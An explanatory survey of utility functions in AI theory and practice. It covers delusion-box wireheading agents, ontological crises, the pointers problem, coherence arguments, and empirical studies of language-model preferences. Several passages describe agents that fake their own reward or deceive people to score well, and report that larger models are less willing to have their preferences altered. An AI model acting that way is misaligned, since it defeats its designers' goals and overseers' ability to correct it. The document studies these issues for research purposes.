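Consider an agent that gets a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let *p* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it would earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), since the agent can't earn more than 1 per step even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

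*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

This threshold is 67% if honest work yields 0.5 per step and 91% if it yields 0.9. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box is there, so raising the yield of honest work only delays the switch.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents:

- A goal-seeking agent recognizes success by its observations, so it programs the box to show them. In their set-up, each step of delay halves the goal's value. If faking success takes three steps fewer than achieving it, the agent will use the box once *p* is above 1/8.
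- A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. It avoids using the box all the time, because output that it wrote itself tells it nothing about what lies behind the box.

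The reward-seeking agent can fake its reward without changing the rest of each observation, so it still sees the world. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the agent will behave much like one that cares only about survival, because little other than a change to its code can lower its reward.

They argue for most of these results rather than fully proving them. The box also gives the agent complete control over its inputs, which few real robots have. But each agent in the first three cases is maximizing exactly the function its designer wrote, so it isn't malfunctioning.

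### Scoring a variable in a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) starts with how people care about things they can't see. A dog owner at a desk may believe that the dogs are resting happily in the kitchen. This belief comes from a mental model, not from current observations. The owner would gain nothing by watching a film of happy dogs.

An agent that learns its own model can be built to do the same in three steps:

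1. *Learn a model.* Given its history *h* of actions and observations, the agent picks the program *q* with the highest value of P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the program's length. This favors programs that make the history likely, and short programs over long ones.
2. *Locate the variable.* The designer has to describe the variable in advance, before the model exists. The agent looks for the part of the model that fits the description.
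3. *Score it.* The agent usually can't be sure of the hidden states, so it averages over the possible sequences *z* of them: *u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u_q*(*h*, *z*).

Until the model is good enough, a temporary utility function rewards the agent for learning.

Hibbard's toy world has three yes-or-no variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the old value of *s*, and *v* takes the old value of *r*. The new *s* is "yes" if exactly one of the old *r* and *v* was "yes", except that 1% of the time the result is reversed. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*. It can also overwrite both readings with any values, so it has a delusion box. It scores 1 when its guess equals *r*, "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

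The agent can work out that a third variable exists. The two readings usually repeat a cycle of seven patterns, but two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to record the position in a cycle that long. If the agent overwrites the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had happened, so something outside the agent must store the position. Hibbard had a computer try 1,458 simple candidates, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

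The designer's description then fits only *r*. If the agent thinks *r* is "yes" with probability *p*, its best guess has an expected score of *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, so it does best when it is nearly sure of *r*. With unaltered readings it always knows *r*, which is the previous value of *s*. If it overwrites the readings, it misses the 1% exceptions, and after 100 steps its guess would be right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard concludes in Proposition 3 that this agent will not use its delusion box.

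In another example, the agent predicts a variable it can see directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then changes at random, so the agent can be sure of three steps in four and has to guess the other. Its average score is 0.875 with real readings and 0.5 with faked ones.

Both examples reward correct guesses, which gives the agent an extra reason to keep its sensors working. A delivery, by contrast, earns its points whether or not the robot sees it happen. The delivery robot is protected because its history includes its own actions, so after holding up the photograph, it doesn't take the image as evidence of a delivery. Hibbard also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observations.

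Hibbard proves that an agent won't rewrite its utility function to make high scores easy, provided that it judges the change by its present function, makes changes only for a strict gain, and runs on a program that the environment can't read or alter.

### When the description fits nothing

The method doesn't work if the description matches no variable in the learned model or more than one. If the toy world had two hidden variables, for example, "the variable that is not observed" would be ambiguous. The agent would then fail or keep exploring for a match. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, such as "John Smith is healthy", and leaves the matching to recognition software.

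This only moves the difficulty. If the software matched "healthy" to an entry in John Smith's medical records, the agent could score well by editing the records. An inaccurate model can also be dangerous without any tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### When the model changes

If a utility function is defined in terms of an agent's model of the world, it may no longer refer to anything once the agent changes that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where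 an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate each new state into the old model and score the translation. The translation can be uncertain, so it gives a probability φ(*s* | *s*′) that the new state *s*′ corresponds to the old state *s*. The new utility is the average

U_new(*s*′) = Σ φ(*s* | *s*′) × U_old(*s*).

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let either model stand in for the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of sensor readings. Then it adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

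In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the middle cells look alike. It then learns that there are five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search gives the results below. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, in which the four old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

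| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if the old cells score 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also can't supply preferences that couldn't be expressed in the old model. Suppose the delivery robot's new model has separate states for samples that arrive cold and samples that arrive warm. If both correspond to "delivered" in the old model, both get 50 points, even if warmth ruins the sample.

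### The pointers problem

Two agents can have different models of the world, which causes trouble when one tries to help the other. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people mostly care about latent variables, which are things they infer using their mental models and don't sense directly. Examples include other people's happiness and even trees, since the eye receives only light. People want these things to be a certain way in reality, not just to believe that they are. To help, an AI must therefore work out what each of these variables corresponds to in the world or in its own model.

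Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures show news reports of mass graves, but they notice nothing wrong if the killings never reached the news. The AI may then conclude that people want mass killings kept quiet, because it has learned how they rate pictures rather than what they value.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't solve this, because they would have to foresee what each action leads to. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval scholar's. Watching how people behave isn't enough either, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, and none of their choices will show it.

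If the AI plans with the person's model, it will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but the AI's own better model may not include the things the person cares about. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The problem is easier for something like trees, which are found all over the world, so any agent that models the world well has a reason to notice the pattern.

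In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) gives a more realistic example. People talk about depression as a single underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI's model might contain all of these problems in detail but have no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't settle for convincing people that depression is cured or go back to their cruder model.

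One approach is to find the best translation between the two models, much as de Blanc does. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognize this instead of acting on a bad one. Demski would have people judge, by their own standards, whether the AI's estimates track what they care about. For example, a patient can reasonably trust a psychiatrist's assessment of depression over their own without understanding the theory behind it. The AI's estimates have to agree with the truth as people conceive of it, because an AI that aimed to agree with people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

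This still leaves cases where people don't know what they would want. A society might justify honesty, diligence and not killing relatives by the need to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they could keep all these values, drop them all, or keep the ones they think they would have come to hold anyway. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to choose. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses a similar case, in which someone asks whether a creature has a soul but really cares about its moral status. An adviser could explain the difference or just answer the question about moral status.

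### Preferences without complete worlds

Some of these difficulties come from assuming that a utility function must score complete descriptions of the world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a view called "reductive utility", which has three parts:

- A possible world is a full physical description of the universe.
- Utility is a function of such worlds.
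- A computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

On this view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. Demski prefers a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which the philosopher John Broome calls "radically different from Savage's". The agent gives a probability and a value directly to events, such as "the sample arrives", and there don't have to be any complete worlds underneath. The values only have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

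V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the delivery robot expects a quick delivery with probability 0.6 and a slow one with probability 0.2, and values them at 48 and 42. The event "the sample arrives" must then have a value of (28.8 + 8.4)/0.8 = 46.5. The robot can later divide quick deliveries into warm and cold ones, as long as their values average 48 when weighted by probability. It can keep adding detail, even about quantum fields, without ever having to describe a complete world. Any ordinary utility function can be converted to event values by averaging it over the worlds in which each event happens, so starting with events doesn't exclude any of these functions.

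In Demski's argument about computation, an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program reading an endless history can stop when it finds a press, but it will search forever if there is none, so no program can calculate this utility for every history. An agent that values events needs only a probability of ever pressing the button, which it updates daily. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of never pressing, a 45% chance of pressing on the first day, and half the previous day's chance on each later day. Its expected utility is 8 at the start and falls to about 0.6 after three days without a press. The agent presses at once because doing so is worth 10.

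### Replies to Demski

In a review of Demski's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that changing models is a real problem, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory only hints at a solution. The theory doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how observations should change their values. In the example of the warm and cold samples, it requires only that the two values average 48. If the two are equally likely, values of 96 and 0 meet that requirement as well as 48 and 48 do.

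Kosoy also denies that utility functions must be abandoned. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them and replaces single probabilities with sets of probability distributions, though she acknowledges that it has drawbacks. A utility function can also still be defined over everyday things, such as people, while the agent treats the finer physics it learns as extra detail about how those things behave.

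Kosoy alters the button example to address computation. Suppose somebody picks a program at random, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. Anyone can simulate this process for any number of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program ever stops, which no algorithm can calculate. Valuing events instead of worlds doesn't help, because the value of the event is now uncomputable too. Kosoy doubts that agents need such preferences.

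Ben Pace, another reviewer, was persuaded by Demski's starting point. Someone who woke up in a world of wands and spells could still form beliefs and act on them, so their preferences can't depend on having the right physics from the start. Demski later said that the essay had set up a false dichotomy by combining the case for valuing events with a separate point about computation. The case for events still holds, since it doesn't depend on the button, but it only allows an agent to have values in a new model and doesn't determine what they should be.

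### An ideal agent that runs out of predictions

Even an ideal agent with unlimited computing power may have gaps in its picture of the world. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment a program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build it because no computer could carry out its calculations.

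In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward with a general utility function of its history, partly because of the worry that an agent rewarded from outside would try to take control of the reward.

A general function raises a question that rewards had mostly hidden. Some of the programs stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can weed all of them out. The probabilities of the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways to treat the missing probability:

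- *As death.* The history ends there, so the utility function must also score histories that stop.
- *As ignorance.* Anything could happen next. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. Mathematicians call the result a Choquet integral.

The choice can reverse what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, the second's by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the calculation assumes the worst outcome once the predictions stop, which is a reward of 1 on every step from then on, since this environment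 has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

Treating a gap in the predictions as death agrees with assuming the worst continuation if rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then brings no reward, just like death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a gap usually means death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The pessimistic version has a technical advantage, since under suitable conditions a program can approximate its values from below, which isn't generally possible with the death version.

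They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets utility 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*, waiting one more step always gives slightly more, but waiting forever gives nothing. Demski's button function isn't continuous either, but it does have a best policy, which is to press at once.

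Wyeth and Hutter's theory allows a very wide range of goals, but its utility functions score histories of actions and observations. If the designer writes a function that scores the observations themselves, the agent will still have a reason to use a delusion box. To avoid this, the function would have to score something outside the agent, using the history as evidence about it, as Hibbard's does, and the designer would still have to describe that thing.

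## Whether people and AI systems have utility functions

The delivery robot has a utility function because a designer wrote one into its program. Nobody writes one for a person, and developers don't write one for a language model either. Someone who says that a person or a language model has a utility function may mean any of three things:

- *A description.* Some utility function fits what the agent does.
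- *A standard.* A rational agent ought to choose as if it were maximizing a utility function.
- *A mechanism.* Something inside the agent represents utilities, and these guide its choices.

The claims that an agent acts as if it has a utility function, that it contains one, and that it ought to maximize expected utility can each be true without the others. A thermostat set to 20 degrees acts as if it prefers 20 degrees to 18, but it contains only a switch that responds to temperature. A gambler may agree that they ought to maximize expected utility and still fail to do it.

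The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* means treating a system as if it had goals and beliefs because this helps to predict its behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers it increasingly useful for describing AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

### The coherence argument

The usual argument for utility as a standard is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can give up things it values and get nothing in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this following a dominated strategy in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

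The tea drinker with circular preferences, who pays three pennies to end up with tea again, is the simplest case. A less obvious money pump works on people with Allais's preferences. Yudkowsky uses these gambles:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people pick A in choice 1 and B in choice 2, a pattern that no utility function fits. Choice 2 is the same as tossing a coin and facing choice 1 only on tails, which makes the pump possible:

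1. A switch is set to A. In one minute, somebody will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever option the switch selects from choice 1.
2. Before the toss, the agent is in effect facing choice 2, where it prefers B. It pays a penny to move the switch to B.
3. The coin lands tails. The agent now faces choice 1, where it prefers A, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

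The agent gets $1 million minus two cents. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have lost one cent and won nothing. Either way, it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

An agent that knows the rules can avoid being exploited in two ways. It can refuse to pay the first penny because it foresees that it would move the switch back. Or it can pay the first penny and stick to B after tails, as the precommitted CVaR agent sticks to its gamble. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that giving up independence doesn't make an agent exploitable. But the agent that sticks to B has to take a gamble that it would reject if somebody offered it without a coin toss beforehand. Allais and his critics disagreed about whether that is irrational.

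Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He also doesn't say in the essay what an agent should want. Six different rankings of three pizza toppings would each keep a customer from paying for a series of trades that ends with the original topping.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. The argument appears in Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Suppose outcomes are whole histories, and let

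U(*h*) = 1 if the agent acts throughout *h* exactly as it really does, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

The agent maximizes this function whatever it does. The tea drinker's function gives 1 to the history in which they pay three pennies for nothing, so they haven't lost anything they value. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a function that gives 1 to its exact sequence of twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that coherence in this sense is consistent with any behaviour.

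This matters for AI safety because some researchers have used the coherence argument to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals, and will therefore gather resources and resist being switched off. A robot that only wants to twitch in a certain order has little reason to do either. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

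Defenders of the coherence argument reply that it was always about simple functions of the state of the world. If the tea drinker cares only about which drink and how much money they end up with, then having the same tea and three fewer pennies is worse than not trading. The money pump then reveals a real mistake, because no utility function that ranks more money above less can make the circuit worthwhile.

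But the axioms don't require an agent to care only about final states, and people often also care about what happens along the way. Someone who pays for a taxi ride that ends where it began may have wanted to see the city. The parents of the child with the robot nanny care whether the robot pushed the child into the water, even if the child ends up safe and dry. An observer who sees someone go in a circle therefore has to know what that person cares about before calling it a loss.

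Requiring the function to be simple helps more. Shah's function for an agent that has made a thousand yes-or-no choices is as long as a list of those choices, and it can't predict the next one. "Win the game" is three words long and predicts a great deal about a chess program, including how it will respond to positions it has never met. A shorter function that predicts more is a better description, so how well a utility function describes an agent is a matter of degree, with no sharp line below which the agent has none.

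Another reply is that training favors agents that care about outcomes. Developers who score an agent by its results will penalize running in circles, whatever the agent prefers. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence pushes agents in this direction, even if it doesn't guarantee where they end up. This is a reasonable prediction, but it depends on how developers train agents and how well the training works. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, so a trained agent can still go in circles.

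### Whether incoherent agents have to lose

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks the argument at an earlier point. Writers on AI safety had said for about fifteen years that theorems prove an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them says this:

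| Theorem | What it says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and Savage's | Preferences that meet certain axioms can be represented by expected utility, and others can't | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

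There are money pumps for each of the four axioms, including some in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. But these need extra assumptions, and Gustafsson's pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume that completeness holds. Thornley therefore concentrates on completeness.

An agent violates completeness if it has a *preferential gap*, like the one between the military career and the priesthood. Suppose an agent has a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't create a preference. If the agent holds the egg and a dollar, it may swap both for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album. It may then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

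Nothing in its preferences forced it to make both swaps, however. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule: never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, the rule forbids it to take the egg alone, so it keeps the album. This is never against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump for completeness, and that it never requires the agent to act against a preference if three conditions hold:

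- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can work out what it would do later and take this into account.

An agent that follows this rule has to remember what it turned down. Its choice between the album and the egg depends on how it got the album, so an observer who sees only the last choice can't tell what the agent prefers.

Some critics complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Thornley responded by quoting writers who describe theorems that fit his definition, including one who says that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources.

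A more substantial reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences tend to close when it plans ahead. Suppose a robot has separate scores for work and safety and no exchange rate between them. It expects one of two equally likely offers. One adds 3 to work and takes 1 from safety, and the other takes 1 from work and adds 3 to safety. If the robot refuses both, it gains nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever comes, it gains an average of 1 point on each score. It will then behave as if it had an exchange rate.

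This only partly closes the gap, because accepting both offers is consistent with valuing a point of safety at anything from a third of a point of work to three points of work. The robot also has to be able to predict the offers and commit itself. The reply makes it more likely that capable agents will look roughly like utility maximizers, but it doesn't prove that they must.

An agent that obeys the axioms may still make dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that Savage's axioms can conflict with dominance when there are infinitely many possible states. If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the axioms force each one to have a probability of zero. Consider an act that gains 1 unit of utility in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3 and so on. The first thousand states together have a probability of zero, and every later state gains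 less than 1/1,000, so the expected gain is less than 1/1,000. The same argument works for any number of states, so the expected gain is zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between this act and gaining nothing, even though the act is better in every state. A robot that can distinguish only finitely many states doesn't have this problem.

### What language models choose

Researchers can test whether a utility function describes a language model's preferences, because the model will answer thousands of questions about them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer only "A" or "B" to show which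 they would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on a standard bell curve into a probability. If two means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the language model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

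This is a better test than finding some function over histories, because it could have failed. The researchers checked the fitted utilities against comparisons they hadn't used in the fitting, and the predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. Circular preferences also became rare. Random choice between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was under 1%.

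For larger models, the fitted utility of a lottery was also closer to its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This held even when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with the winner of a future election. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities are a useful but incomplete guide to what a model will say in a different format.

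The evidence for a mechanism comes from the models' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity while it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the formula did nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the models' answers. The information is therefore present in these models, but they may not use it to choose. A stronger test would change the internal activity and check whether the choices change to match.

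### The values they found

Some of the values were disturbing. To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* units of each good, then found the quantities with equal utility. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's.

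The exact ratios may be unreliable. On a logarithmic curve, the 90 lives added in going from 10 to 100 add only as much utility as the 9 added in going from 1 to 10. The model's answers may partly reflect how large a number sounds. The curves are also so flat that a modest difference between two of them becomes a large ratio of lives.

Other results included:

- On 150 US policy proposals, the models' views were similar to one another and leaned left.
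- Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Their attitude to non-coercive power was moderately favorable and didn't change with size.
- Larger models were less willing to have their preferences reversed in future. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.
- GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Its discounting per month was steepest at first and then levelled off.

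Larger models had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. They also tried to change a model's utilities by training a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The simulated citizens had profiles from US census data and voted on pairs of outcomes. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in comparisons it hadn't been trained on. A language model played the citizens, so their votes may not match those of real people.

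### How far the answers depend on wording and order

If a model's answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked, the fitted utilities reflect the questions as much as the model's preferences. The order of the options clearly affected the answers. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each outcome.

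When a model always picks the same letter, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the format gives no direct way to express. That is plausible, but a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way. Researchers could tell indifference from a preferential gap by sweetening one outcome slightly, as philosophers do with the two careers.

Changes in wording mattered less in the paper's own checks. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings of the question, typing errors and different labels for the options. They also stayed stable when the question came after a long software log. But these checks all asked the model which of two described worlds it would prefer. The earlier experiment, which described the same payoffs as insurance, a bet or a trade, was a harder test, and small models often failed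 it.

### Working out costs from decisions

A model's decisions may imply different preferences from the ones it reports when asked. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred the losses that models seem to assign to mistakes in medical diagnosis. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young children. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal or high reasoning.

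For each patient, a model gave the probability of the condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The thresholds between these actions depend on the relative costs of errors and deferring. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 5, and deferring 0.5. If *p* is the probability of illness, ruling it out is best when 5*p* is below 0.5, which means *p* is below 10%. Diagnosing it is best when 1 − *p* is below 0.5, which means *p* is above 50%. In between, the model should defer. Someone who saw only the decisions and the probabilities could use the 10% and 50% thresholds to calculate the ratios between the costs.

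Because real decisions are less tidy, the researchers assumed that

P(action) ∝ e^(−expected loss of the action)

and found the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. The method also needs the model's true beliefs. If the model in the example really believed in a 5% risk whenever it said 10%, the implied cost of a missed illness would be 10 instead of 5. Adding random errors of about 10% to the stated probabilities changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%, but this wouldn't reveal a consistent bias.

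The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one according to different sets of costs:

| | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs it says it uses | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

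A utility function therefore describes most of the models' decisions, but their own descriptions of that function were unreliable. These descriptions usually overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. A user who asks a model about its priorities may get an answer that doesn't match its decisions.

A high score in the first column isn't always impressive, because some models deferred almost every time in some of the tasks, and a model that always defers fits any cost function that assigns almost no cost to deferring. This is a milder version of Shah's problem.

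The last column is evidence against a single stable utility function. The researchers gave each model its own earlier probability estimate and asked for a decision. The estimate added no medical evidence, yet the models became more decisive, as if deferring had become worse relative to a false alarm. A model might treat the estimate as a second opinion because it came from a separate conversation, but that would be a change in belief and shouldn't make deferring worse.

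Giving models the true probabilities had a similar effect. The researchers predicted how much the models' decisions would improve if only their beliefs changed, but these predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. When the predictions also allowed for a change in the implied costs, the correlation was 0.75.

Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their implied costs in the right direction, but many fell short of the target or overshot it. The implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

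Developers could train models to be more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalties that are zero whenever some utility function and set of beliefs could explain a model's behaviour. The paper notes that a consistent model could have any objective, so the penalties can't replace other checks. For example, the penalties would be zero for a model that consistently sacrificed ten lives to save one.

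### Whether preferences can stand in for human values

Many methods for aligning AI with people assume that people have utility functions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the "preferentist" approach. It holds that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that to be rational is to maximize expected utility. Its proponents conclude that an AI should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of everyone it serves.

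The usual description of people allows for errors. The probability that someone makes a choice *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ e^(β × EU(*c*)),

which is the same kind of formula that Yamin and colleagues used for language models. As in inverse reward design, a higher β means more reliable choices. But people's mistakes aren't random. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease example, most people reversed their choice when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. An AI using this formula would have to conclude that they value the same 200 survivors differently in the two versions.

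Adding known biases to the formula corrects only for those biases. Behaviour alone isn't enough to learn the biases, because reversing the sign of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a person is trying to get what they want or trying to avoid it. We rule out the second because of what we already know about people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing. Suppose someone prefers one job to another because the second would involve deceiving customers. A utility of 8 for the first job and 3 for the second records the preference but not the reason. An AI given only these numbers couldn't predict that the person would change their mind if the second employer became honest.

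One proposal is to align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, which the people they affect should negotiate and agree on. A tutor, for example, should sometimes refuse to give a student the answer, even when the student would prefer it. Its proponents also think that an AI can be a useful tool if its preferences are coherent within its own task, without one utility function covering everything. This approach avoids putting every value on one scale, but people disagree about what a good tutor or assistant does, and the system still needs some way to choose when two standards conflict.

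Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to see how the field treats values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute, which Smart and colleagues say can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. They also found researchers replacing human judges with language models, which leaves people fewer chances to object.

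The sample probably overstates how much the field relies on preferences. It came from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited influential work on training AI with human feedback, and that training usually involves asking people which of two answers they prefer.

### Utility as an idealization

Defenders of utility functions can accept much of this, because they needn't claim that people calculate with them. Yudkowsky uses the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible and has these options:

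| Option | Cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 |
| A liver transplant for one child | $1,000,000 | 1 |

An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down the other two options saves one life for $1 million, when they could have saved 103 for $110,000. To avoid this kind of waste, they have to choose roughly as if a life had a consistent price, even if they never think of one or find the idea offensive. At a price of $500,000 per life, they would take the other two options and reject the transplant.

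The argument also doesn't require them to value all lives equally. They could count a child's life as worth five times a grandparent's, as long as they kept to that ratio. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems. A very capable AI might still look coherent to people, because they couldn't find its mistakes.

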